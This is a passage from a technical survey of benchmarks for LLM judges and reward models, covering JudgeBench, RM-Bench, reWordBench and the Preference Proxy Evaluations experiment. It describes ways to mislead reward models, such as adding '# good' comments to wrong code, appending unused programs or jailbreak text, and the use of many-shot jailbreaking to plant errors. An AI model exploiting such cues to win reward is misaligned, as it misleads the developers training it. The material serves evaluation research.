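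Some of the lowest scores mainly reflect a judge's tendency to repeat one verdict. Mistral-7B scored 7.4% with the plain prompt because it picked the first answer in 624 of 700 verdicts. With a longer prompt, it declared a tie in 618 of 700 and scored 6.6%. Neither score is good evidence of how well the model can recognise a wrong answer.

Tan and colleagues also conclude that reward models generally outperform LLM judges, but the two had different chance levels. Skywork's reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, and its LLM judge built on the same model scored 53.4%. The table splits the results of that judge and its larger version into counts, using the published inconsistency rates.

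| Skywork judge | Right in both orders | Verdict changed | Wrong in both orders | Accuracy per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 187 | 66 | 97 | 62.9% |
| 70B | 201 | 64 | 85 | 66.6% |

Measured one order at a time, the 8B judge was as accurate as the reward model of the same size, and the 70B judge was more accurate than any of the paper's five reward models. The paper also contrasts the 8B reward model's 62.3% with the 40.9% that Llama 3.1 8B scored as a prompted judge. Measuring one order at a time would close that gap if Llama's verdict changed with the order on 43% of the pairs, which is about the rate for Auto-J, one of the fine-tuned judges.

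The JudgeBench score combines failures to notice an error with verdicts that change when the order of the answers changes. These are different faults, and reward models avoid the second by design.

### The original results

Most of the LLM judges in the paper used the Arena-Hard prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer first, then compare both responses with it and identify any mistakes. The table gives percentage scores for two reward models and three LLM judges that used this prompt.

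| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| o3-mini (high) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 63.0 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 54.8 | 59.4 |

The models that reasoned at length before answering did best. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its low reasoning setting, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. On LLMBar, by contrast, brief written reasoning had made GPT-4 slightly less accurate. Finding an error in a logic puzzle usually takes more steps than noticing that an answer is off topic.

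The five reward models scored between 59.4% and 64.3% overall, but they did no better than guessing on contest programming problems. Four of them got 21 of the 42 pairs right and the fifth got 23, while o3-mini at its high setting got all 42. A policy trained on such problems with one of these reward models would get almost no information about whether its programs worked.

Reward models had scored up to 97% on the mathematics and code pairs in RewardBench's Reasoning section. Tan and colleagues suspect contamination, because one source of those pairs is widely used to train reward models. Scoring rules can't explain the drop on JudgeBench, since a reward model that guessed at random would get 50% on either benchmark.

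A score near 60% on 350 pairs has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, and the margin for a single category can reach 15 points. To check whether the set was large enough, Tan and colleagues expanded the knowledge category from 154 pairs to 770. Six judges kept the same ranking, though their scores moved by up to 4 points.

### Solving a question and judging its answers

If judging is easier than solving, a judge could supervise a policy on questions the judge can't answer itself. Tan and colleagues tested whether judging is easier by having four models answer the JudgeBench questions and comparing the results with the same models' scores as judges. Each cell gives the percentage of questions solved, then the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

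| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 | 54.6 / 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 | 64.6 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.9 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 57.7 / 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 47.1 |

(The paper gives Llama's mathematics solving score as 63.3%, but that isn't a possible result on 56 questions. It matches 62 of the 98 reasoning questions, so the two columns were evidently swapped, and the table here corrects this.)

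Overall, the solving and judging scores are close, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. Some of this agreement comes from the set-up. The Arena-Hard prompt tells the judge to solve the question before comparing the answers, so a model that can't solve it has a poor reference to compare them against. The choice of questions also pushes GPT-4o's solving score towards the middle, because JudgeBench keeps only questions that GPT-4o gets right some of the time. Similar averages also don't show that the questions a model fails to solve are the ones it misjudges.

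The agreement between solving and judging does not hold in coding. Claude solved 37 of the 42 problems but earned the point as a judge on only 27. Gemini solved 27 and judged 11 correctly, about what random guessing would score. A model solving a problem can write the program however it likes, but a judge has to find a bug in an unfamiliar program, and the scoring rule requires it to be right twice. In mathematics, all four models did better as judges than as solvers, perhaps because comparing two different final answers helps the judge locate the error.

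*JURIST* (2026) is stronger evidence that a judge doesn't have to be as capable as the model it judges. Its judge has only 1.7 billion parameters and was trained to choose among programs written by much larger models. On LiveCodeBench problems where DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had written both working and faulty programs, the judge's choice worked 90.2% of the time, compared with 53.2% for a random choice. On the hard ones, the figures were 95.9% and 47.9%. A model that small would be unlikely to solve many of the hard problems itself. It may have learned to recognise features that tend to accompany working code, rather than to check each program. Those features could become unreliable once a policy trained on the judge's verdicts started to imitate them.

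### When a model judges its own answers

Tan and colleagues repeated the pipeline with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the answers, which produced 270 pairs. Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's.

Claude's drop of 19.5 points isn't all due to judging its own answers. GPT-4o should have found Claude's pairs easier than its own, but it did slightly worse on them, so they were probably harder in general. Suppose that judging its own answers costs either model $h$ points, and that Claude's pairs are $d$ points harder for both. Then

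$$d + h = 19.5, \qquad d - h = 2.7$$

which gives a penalty of about 8 points for judging one's own answers and about 11 points for the harder pairs. The equal penalties are only an assumption, but the calculation shows that Claude's drop overstates the handicap.

Part of the handicap comes from how the pairs are chosen, since each set contains questions that the answering model handles unreliably. But something similar happens when a developer uses a model to judge its own samples in training. The judge's verdict matters most on questions where the samples include both right and wrong answers, and those are the questions on which the model is unsure.

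### Scores in 2026

By September 2026, the best judges were scoring above 90% on JudgeBench pairs, but under an easier rule. Cao and colleagues tested 21 models on 154 pairs, a quarter of the 617 they had collected from all JudgeBench categories. The Knowledge category also happens to have 154 pairs. Since the original set has only 350 pairs, the 617 must include most of the 270 that Claude wrote.

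They asked for each overall verdict with the two answers in only one order, so a judge that guessed would score 50%. If a judge would be equally accurate with the answers in the other order, its score under the original rule must fall within the range in the last column.

| Judge | Accuracy in one order | Possible score under the two-order rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5% | 87–94% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9% | 82–91% |
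| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89.6% | 79–90% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.2% | 62–81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4% | 43–71% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 66.9% | 34–67% |

Kimi-K3 would probably beat o3-mini's 80.9% even at the bottom of its range. For the weaker judges, the range is too wide for a useful comparison with the 2024 scores. Kimi-K3's accuracy also has a margin of error of about 4 points. The pairs have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training.

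Size doesn't explain the ranking. Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters, did better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.7 trillion. How long each model reasons before its verdict may matter more, as it did for o3-mini.

Other recent papers use different subsets and rules. *Judging the Justification* (2026) requires a correct verdict in both orders, as the original does, but lists GPT-4o at 59.8% instead of 56.6%. The higher figure is the unweighted average of the four category scores, so the 42 coding pairs count as much as the 154 knowledge pairs. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists both figures for GPT-4o in the same table. It also lists DeepSeek-R1 at 78.8%, compared with 73.1% over all pairs. Its row labeled "o3-mini" contains the category scores that the original paper reported for o1-mini.

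JudgeBench scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same pairs, showed the answers in the same number of orders and averaged the results in the same way. *JudgePanel* (2026) uses 620 pairs, the number in the GPT-4o and Claude sets combined. Its main accuracy figure excludes judge outputs from which it can't extract a verdict, and it separately reports the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders as "stable accuracy". *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists judges that score one response at a time alongside judges that compare two. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) tests its judge on a smaller subset and caps how much the judge may write.

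Two of the 2026 papers raised judges' scores by training the judges on their reasoning as well as their verdicts. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) rewards a judge when its stated reasons are consistent with human reasoning, and reports gains of more than 7% on JudgeBench for both of its models. It concludes that training on verdicts alone doesn't teach a judge to tell reliably whether code is correct. Rewarding the reasoning alone also failed, because the judge produced verdicts that contradicted its reasons. *Judging the Justification* ranked judgments with correct verdicts by the quality of their justification and added them to the training data as preference pairs. This raised the share of answer pairs judged correctly in both orders by up to 6.2 points.

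### What a high score means for training on hard questions

In training, a judge usually compares several answers that one policy wrote to the same question. JudgeBench pairs resemble this more closely than LLMBar pairs do. A high score therefore suggests that the judge can reward the correct answer when the policy produces both correct and incorrect ones, at least on questions of similar difficulty.

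A developer could use Skywork's 70B judge, which has a moderate score, to label pairs for DPO, asking for verdicts in both orders and dropping the 64 pairs on which the verdicts conflict. Of the 286 remaining labels, 201 (70%) would be correct. The other 30% would train the policy to prefer a wrong answer. By the same reasoning, at least 93% of Kimi-K3's labels would be correct, provided it was equally accurate in both orders.

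But on many training questions, a model's answers are all correct or all wrong. Tan and colleagues drew 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, and GPT-4o gave both correct and incorrect answers to only 347 of them. JudgeBench leaves out the other 75%. A developer would need an answer key to leave such questions out of training too. Without the key, the developer would still have the judge rank the answers to them, and style would be more likely to decide the order.

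Judges that do well on JudgeBench may also do worse on harder tasks. *AgentJudgeBench*, a 2026 benchmark of 3,808 workflows in which an AI agent calls software tools, finds that judges become much less reliable as the tasks get harder. When judging hard tasks without a reference solution, every judge levelled off at 77% to 82% accuracy, whatever its size.

A reward model could score perfectly on JudgeBench and still strongly favor style. For example, a model that gives two points for a correct answer and three for polish would always prefer the correct answer when both are equally polished, but would always prefer the wrong one when only that one is polished. To follow Tan and colleagues' ranking of criteria, a reward model would have to give correctness more weight than all the stylistic advantages an answer could have, and few JudgeBench pairs test this.

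Tests that add cues suggest that this is a real problem. Most of the strong models that Lai and colleagues tested did no better than guessing on JudgeBench-Pro, where the wrong answers had been made more attractive. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were equally accurate on unaltered pairs, but length misled o4-mini almost three times as often as Claude.

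## RM-Bench and reWordBench, which vary the form of an answer and keep its content

JudgeBench pairs rarely test how a judge weighs style against correctness. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly. They rewrote every correct and wrong answer in three styles, then had reward models compare each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one.

### How RM-Bench makes its answers

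GPT-4o wrote all the correct answers. The source of the wrong ones depends on the kind of prompt.

| Prompts | Number | Source of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 183 | GPT-4o inserts a factual error into the correct answer |
| Mathematics | 529 | One of GPT-4o's failed attempts |
| Code | 228 | One of GPT-4o's failed attempts |
| Safety, harmful request | 284 | An uncensored Llama model complies |
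| Safety, harmless request | 157 | GPT-4o refuses, after an instruction to be over-cautious |

Liu and colleagues produced the factual errors with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of unwanted behaviour until the model continues the pattern. Their prompt contains 23 examples of how to corrupt a sentence, one of which changes the number of cruciate ligaments in the human knee from two to three. Human annotators then checked each pair and dropped it if the answer meant to be correct contained a mistake or the one meant to be wrong didn't.

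The paper gives the number of chat prompts as 183 in one place and 129 in another. Its published chat percentages are consistent with 183. *AdaJudge* (2026), a later paper on reward models, reports about 1,330 prompts in the whole benchmark, which is consistent with 129. Newer chat scores may therefore be based on fewer prompts than the original ones.

The mathematics and code pairs are built much like JudgeBench's. In one code item, the program has to round a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so 14.5 should become 15. The wrong program calls Python's built-in rounding function, which turns 14.5 into 14. The two longer versions of this answer also include the false claim that the function rounds halves away from zero. The safety pairs are much less subtle, because one answer refuses and the other complies.

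The richest style is the one GPT-4o normally produces, a long answer with Markdown headings and lists. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the formatting without changing the content, which gave a detailed plain-text version, and then summarise that version to give a concise one. The styles differ in length far more for chat than for code. Correct chat answers average 40 tokens in the concise style and 423 with Markdown, while correct code answers average 503 and 664.

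In chat, the concise version loses most of the explanation as well as the formatting. Someone trying to understand a topic might reasonably prefer a long explanation with one wrong term to a single correct sentence. RM-Bench's labels are based on the assumption that factual accuracy comes first.

### Nine comparisons and what an average hides

Call the concise style 1, detailed plain text 2 and detailed Markdown 3, and let $A_{ij}$ be the reward model's accuracy when the correct answer has style $i$ and the wrong one has style $j$. This gives a grid of nine accuracies, which Liu and colleagues reduce to three:

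$$\text{easy} = \frac{A_{21}+A_{31}+A_{32}}{3}, \qquad \text{normal} = \frac{A_{11}+A_{22}+A_{33}}{3}, \qquad \text{hard} = \frac{A_{12}+A_{13}+A_{23}}{3}$$

The correct answer has the richer style in the easy comparisons, the wrong answer does in the hard ones, and both have the same style in the normal ones.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for correctness and 0.6 for each step up in style. The table shows each answer's score in brackets and the correct answer's lead in each comparison.

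| Correct answer | Wrong, concise (0) | Wrong, detailed (0.6) | Wrong, Markdown (1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise (1.0) | +1.0 | +0.4 | **−0.2** |
| Detailed (1.6) | +1.6 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Markdown (2.2) | +2.2 | +1.6 | +1.0 |

On every prompt, the reward model makes the same single error, scoring the wrong answer in Markdown above the concise correct answer. It gets 8 of the 9 comparisons right (89%), including 2 of the 3 hard ones, but its accuracy in that cell of the grid is 0%. A policy trained on its scores could also gain more by expanding and formatting a wrong answer (1.2 points) than by correcting it (1 point).

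These accuracies are also only a coarse measure of the bias, because any style step between 0.5 and 1 point would produce the same results. With a step below 0.5, the reward model would make no errors. With a step above 1, it would fail every hard comparison and still average 67%. A reward model that looked only at style would get all the easy comparisons right, half the normal ones and none of the hard ones, for an average of 50%, the same as random guessing.

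### Results when the wrong answer looks better

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The table's last column averages the hard accuracies for chat, mathematics and code, but not safety. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Hard, without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 31.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 | 47.9 |
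| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 | 69.0 | 38.2 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 67.0 | 32.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 | 61.0 |
| Tulu-v2.5-13B, Chatbot Arena data | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 | 14.0 |

The Skywork model had the highest average, but its hard accuracy was 46.6%, slightly below chance. A score of 93% on the hard safety comparisons raised that figure. On the other hard comparisons, the model scored only 34% in chat, 28% in mathematics and 31% in code.

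The low scores in chat and code have different causes. In chat, the Skywork model was right 80% of the time when both answers had the same style, so it could usually detect the factual error but gave style more weight. In code, it was right only 57% of the time when the styles matched, so it could hardly tell working programs from faulty ones, and its choices depended largely on style.

The Tulu model trained on Chatbot Arena votes came close to judging by style alone. SOLAR had the opposite preference and was more accurate when the correct answer was the plainer one, which partly explains its hard accuracy of 69.4%. A reward model unaffected by style would have similar easy and hard accuracies, so the difference between the two measures style bias better than hard accuracy alone.

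Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B is the FsfairX model with Park and colleagues' specially made pairs added to its training. These pairs raised hard accuracy from 19% to 39% in chat and from 42% to 48% in mathematics, but lowered it from 38% to 27% in code. This fits the earlier evidence that training on such pairs gives a model a useful but narrow skill.

Liu and colleagues also compared conventional reward models with DPO models trained on the same four preference datasets. The DPO models averaged 2 to 5 points higher. On Nectar, one of the datasets, the DPO model averaged 58.8% and the conventional model 54.1%, but the DPO model's hard accuracy was only 25.4%, compared with 45.4%. A developer choosing by the average would have picked the model with a much stronger style bias.

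Giving style its own score didn't solve the problem either. Nemotron-340B-Reward rates correctness and verbosity separately, but in mathematics and code its correctness ratings for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. The two sets of ratings were clearly separated only in safety.

### Evidence from four trained policies

The RM-Bench abstract reports a strong correlation between benchmark scores and the performance of trained policies. The evidence comes from four reward models in the Tulu-v2.5 series, trained on 60,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, StackExchange, Chatbot Arena and Nectar. Each model supplied the rewards for one PPO run, and all four runs started from the same 13-billion-parameter model and used the same settings.

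Liu and colleagues first tested how much each policy depended on style. They compared its result on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of chat prompts, with and without a statistical correction for length and Markdown. Policies trained with reward models that had higher hard accuracy in chat depended less on style. A similar comparison on AlpacaEval, which corrects only for length, suggested the same.

The four reward models behind this trend had hard accuracies in chat of 52.8%, 20.2%, 15.9% and 12.6%. The model trained on HH-RLHF scored 52.8%, and the other three scores are close together. Most of the trend is therefore the difference between that model and the other three, and some other peculiarity of HH-RLHF could explain it.

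The second test covered mathematics and reasoning, code, and safety, with two benchmarks for each. The correlation between RM-Bench scores and policy performance was 0.55, with a p-value of 0.07, compared with 0.21 and a p-value of 0.51 for RewardBench. Those p-values match 12 data points, or four reward models in three domains. If the points were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. These intervals overlap too much to establish which benchmark predicts policy performance better. The points also aren't independent, because each reward model appears three times.

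Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, reasoning that code answers tend to share one style. The four reward models' normal accuracies on code ranged from 49.1% to 53.7%. With 684 comparisons per model, the margin of error is nearly 4 points, so none of the four was clearly better than guessing, and their ranking on code could be due to chance.

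A third test used best-of-N selection on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Reward models that scored higher on RM-Bench produced larger gains over the policy's default answer. The paper gives no correlation coefficient for this test, and it warns that its results may not carry over to other base models, training methods and settings.

### Changing both answers in reWordBench

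RM-Bench gives the wrong answer a better style than the correct one, whereas *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) mostly makes the same change to both. It alters pairs from RewardBench in 28 ways that shouldn't change which answer is better, though some, such as putting both answers in quotation marks, may make both uglier.

Some alterations follow a fixed template, such as putting spaces around punctuation or adding an instruction to ignore a piece of text. Others imitate ordinary noise, including typos, speech recognition errors, paraphrases by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and homoglyphs, which are characters from another alphabet that look like Latin letters. The rest target code, mathematics or safety.

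Wu and colleagues tested seven reward models and three LLM judges, all near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. The table shows the percentage of pairs that two of the reward models and one of the LLM judges (listed last) ranked correctly before and after some of the alterations.

| Alteration | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B |
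|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the texts | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 95 → 95 |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Homoglyphs | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Mathematics: answer formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| Code: "# bad" after every line of both | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 99 |
| Code: "# bad" on correct, "# good" on wrong | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
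| Code: the other answer added at the end | 93 → 15 | 96 → 39 | 99 → 49 |

Comments have no effect on what a program does. Adding "# bad" to both the correct and the incorrect program made almost no difference, but adding "# good" to the incorrect one reversed most of the Skywork reward model's verdicts. This is particularly worrying for training, because a policy could easily learn to add such comments to its code.

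In the last row, both answers contain the same two programs, one correct and one incorrect, in opposite orders. Only the first program in each answer runs, because it ends with a return statement. In 85% of cases, the Skywork reward model preferred the answer with the correct program second, so it seems to have given more weight to the program that never runs.

The format swap exposes a flaw in RewardBench. Its correct mathematics answers always put the result in a LaTeX box, and its wrong ones always put it under a "# Answer" heading, so a reward model can gain points by recognising the format. When Wu and colleagues exchanged the two formats, the Skywork reward model's score fell by 22 points. This cue may also help explain why reward models did so much worse on JudgeBench than on RewardBench's Reasoning section.

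Not every drop in accuracy is evidence of superficial judgment. One alteration encodes the prompt in a cipher, so a judge can fail because it can't decode it. Another adds jailbreak text to harmful requests. One jailbreak prompt cut the accuracy of Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B from 91% to 8%. That would be a serious failure in a safety judge, but the alteration changes what the prompt asks for. Paraphrases can also change meaning, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of them by hand.

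The drop in accuracy can also understate instability, because verdicts that change from wrong to right cancel out those that change from right to wrong. When Wu and colleagues appended made-up Twitter handles, QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 71% to 80%, so the irrelevant text changed at least 9% of its verdicts. CALM's robustness rate would have counted all those changes.

The model rankings changed too, and the reward model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 alterations. Even when the order of two answers stayed the same, their scores often changed a lot, which could make PPO less stable.

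### Training a reward model to score paraphrases alike

To make reward models more robust, Wu and colleagues added a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. Their reward model learns from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people give responses numerical ratings. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ with human rating $s$, and a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, training minimises the average of

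$$\left(r(x,y) - s\right)^2 + \alpha\left(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\right)^2$$

with $\alpha = 10$. The first term keeps the scores close to the human ratings. Without it, a reward model could avoid the penalty entirely by giving everything the same score.

They compared this with data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as another example with the same rating and so replaces the second term with $(r(x,\tilde{y}) - s)^2$. Suppose that the human rating is 3 and the reward model gives the original 2 points and the paraphrase 4. The augmentation loss is 2, the same as if the reward model gave both versions 2 points, because it depends only on how far each score is from the human rating. The loss with the consistency penalty depends mainly on the difference between the two scores, so it is 41 in the first case and 1 in the second.

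The table shows accuracy in per cent on the original RewardBench pairs and on the altered ones.

| Section | Standard | Augmentation | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The penalty roughly halved the gap in accuracy between original and altered pairs on Chat Hard, from 16.6 points to 8.7. But about half of that improvement came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs, and the rest from a 3.6-point rise on the altered ones. In Safety, the reward model became less accurate on both, and the gap shrank only because accuracy fell more on the original pairs.

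Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on the altered pairs is the better guide to quality, because a reward model can overfit to the original benchmark, RewardBench. Their argument is strong for models at the top of the leaderboard but weaker for the standard reward model, which was trained only on HelpSteer2 and not tuned to RewardBench.

Better evidence for the method is that the reward model also lost less accuracy on the other kinds of alteration, which it had never trained on. In Chat Hard, the accuracy drop on those alterations shrank from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop on paraphrases barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. Many Chat Hard pairs depend on the exact wording of the prompt, so a paraphrase may sometimes remove the detail that made one answer correct.

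*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the benchmark to compare its training method, Crome, with two alternatives on reward models built from Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

### Whether the robust reward model yields better outputs

Wu and colleagues then used the standard and the robust reward model to pick the best of a policy's 64 responses to each prompt. They did this for 2,985 prompts from RewardBench and 3,000 from UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions. In a third test, they fine-tuned the policy on the responses picked for UltraFeedback prompts and had the resulting model write one response to each RewardBench prompt.

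Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the outputs and was instructed to pick the response most people would prefer. In all three tests, it favoured outputs obtained with the robust reward model over those obtained with the standard one, in up to 59% of cases. Outputs chosen by the reward models, or written by policies trained with them, won 60% to 80% of comparisons with the original policy's outputs.

Because LLM judges often favour longer answers, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs that differed by at most three tokens. With best-of-64 selection, the robust reward model won 58% of these comparisons on RewardBench prompts and 57% on UltraFeedback prompts. After fine-tuning, it won 52%. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 pairs, so the margin of error is 6 to 10 points. Length probably doesn't fully explain the advantage in best-of-64 selection, but 52% is no evidence of an advantage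 after fine-tuning, the only test in which the policy changed.

The paper acknowledges that no people rated the outputs. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, also wrote the paraphrases used to train the robust reward model, so that reward model may have become more tolerant of the judge's own way of writing. The comparison shows only that one language model predicted people would like the outputs better, not whether they were more accurate or less padded.

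### Newer judges and the scores that rise to 99%

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues tested 21 LLM judges on only one cell of the RM-Bench grid, in which every pair has a concise correct answer and a detailed, formatted wrong one. The example reward model scored 0% on this cell.

The paper gives two scores for each judge. The first is the accuracy of the judge's ordinary overall verdicts. For the second, the judge also compares the two answers on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. A logistic regression then learns how much weight each attribute should have:

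$$P(\text{first answer is better}) = \sigma\left(b + w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ indicates which answer has more of attribute $k$ according to the judge, and $w_k$ is the learned weight. Cao and colleagues fitted new weights for each dataset on three quarters of its labeled pairs and tested them on the remaining quarter. They replaced the language model's overall verdict with the weighted sum, but left the model and its judgments about the attributes unchanged.

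| Judge | RM-Bench before | RM-Bench after | JudgeBench before | JudgeBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 83.6 | 99.7 | 93.5 | 80.5 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 83.6 | 99.0 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 81.5 | 99.7 | 88.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.7 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 52.8 | 92.0 | 50.6 | 66.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.7 | 94.1 | 61.7 | 63.6 |
| Mean of 21 judges | 65.05 | 94.44 | 73.22 | 70.86 |

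Only the scores before reweighting describe the judges themselves. The best judges usually resist a strong difference in style, but Mistral-Small-24B preferred the wrong answer in 70% of pairs. Even Kimi-K3's 83.6% may overstate how well it resists style. If safety prompts make up a third of the pairs, as they do in the full benchmark, and Kimi-K3 got all of those right, it was right on about 75% of the others.

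The scores after reweighting mostly reflect the choice of pairs. Since the correct answer was always the plain one, the longer answer was correct in only 3.8% of pairs, and a program that always picked the shorter answer would score about 96%. The regression could learn almost the same rule by giving negative weights to detail and formatting. Cao and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation for the gains and note that the other style pairings would need separate tests. A rule that favours plain answers would usually fail on RM-Bench's easy comparisons, where the correct answer is the more elaborate one.

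JudgeBench has no such shortcut, because its correct and incorrect answers have similar styles. After reweighting, 12 of the 21 judges did worse on it, including most of the strongest. Kimi-K3 fell from about 144 correct verdicts out of 154 to 124. Two things probably contributed to the decline. The weighted sum uses only the judge's answers to 87 narrower questions, whereas its original verdict could draw on everything it had worked out about the question. The regression also had only 463 JudgeBench pairs from which to learn 87 weights, or about five pairs per weight. Some weak judges improved, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. Its overall verdicts had been no better than guesses, so replacing them lost little information.

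## The Preference Proxy Evaluations experiment, in which nine reward models each trained a model

The claim that RM-Bench scores predict training outcomes rested on four policies, and in the reWordBench tests a language model rather than people judged the outputs. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a policy with each of nine reward models and collected thousands of human votes on the results. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They wanted to learn which benchmark scores predict a good policy and to test their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

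PPE tests reward models on human preference and on correctness. The human-preference part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on responses by 20 leading models of the time. Accuracy on this part is the share of votes, excluding ties, in which the reward model scores the voter's choice higher. The correctness part uses 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks whose answers can be checked automatically. They cover general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 responses from a single model, and accuracy is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect response in which the reward model scores the correct one higher.

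Neither part contains planted errors. Frick and colleagues argue that a researcher who writes a wrong answer, or prompts a model to give one, also decides what the errors look like, and that the resulting pairs differ from those a reward model encounters in training. LLMBar, Chat Hard and the chat part of RM-Bench are all open to this objection.

### From 128,000 responses to nine policies

The experiment had five steps.

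1. Frick and colleagues assembled 8,000 prompts, of which 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena users, 500 from MMLU-Pro and 500 from the MATH training set.
2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The sampling temperature varied at random to make the responses more diverse.
3. Each reward model scored all 16. Its top-scoring response became the preferred one in a training pair, and the response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The draw was the same for all nine reward models.
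4. DPO trained a copy of the base model on each reward model's 8,000 pairs.
5. From 10 to 16 September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the nine policies with one another and with three unmodified Llama models. They saw the models' names only after voting.

An estimated 6,120 users cast 12,190 votes, or about 190 for each pair of models. At least half of the users voted only once.

All nine reward models ranked the same responses to the same prompts, so differences between the policies come from those rankings or from chance in training and voting.

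### Four policies clearly better than the base model

The table gives each reward model's percentage accuracy on PPE and the Arena score of the policy it trained. The third column covers only the votes that the shorter response won. The last column adjusts the Arena score for length and formatting.

| Reward model | Human preference | Shorter response won | Correctness | Arena score | Style-controlled score |
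|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 55.8 | 69 | 1216 | 1209 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 54.0 | 62 | 1209 | 1203 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 45.8 | 60 | 1204 | 1201 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 54.0 | 64 | 1200 | 1197 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 56.8 | 61 | 1189 | 1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 54.7 | 61 | 1176 | 1171 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 54.5 | 56 | 1173 | 1170 |
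| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 52.4 | 63 | 1173 | 1170 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 62.7 | 61 | 1172 | 1170 |
| Program that picks the longer response | 59.8 | 6.1 | 46 | – | – |
| Base model, no reward model | – | – | – | 1178 | 1177 |

Arena scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, on a scale where a lead of $d$ points means a win probability of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

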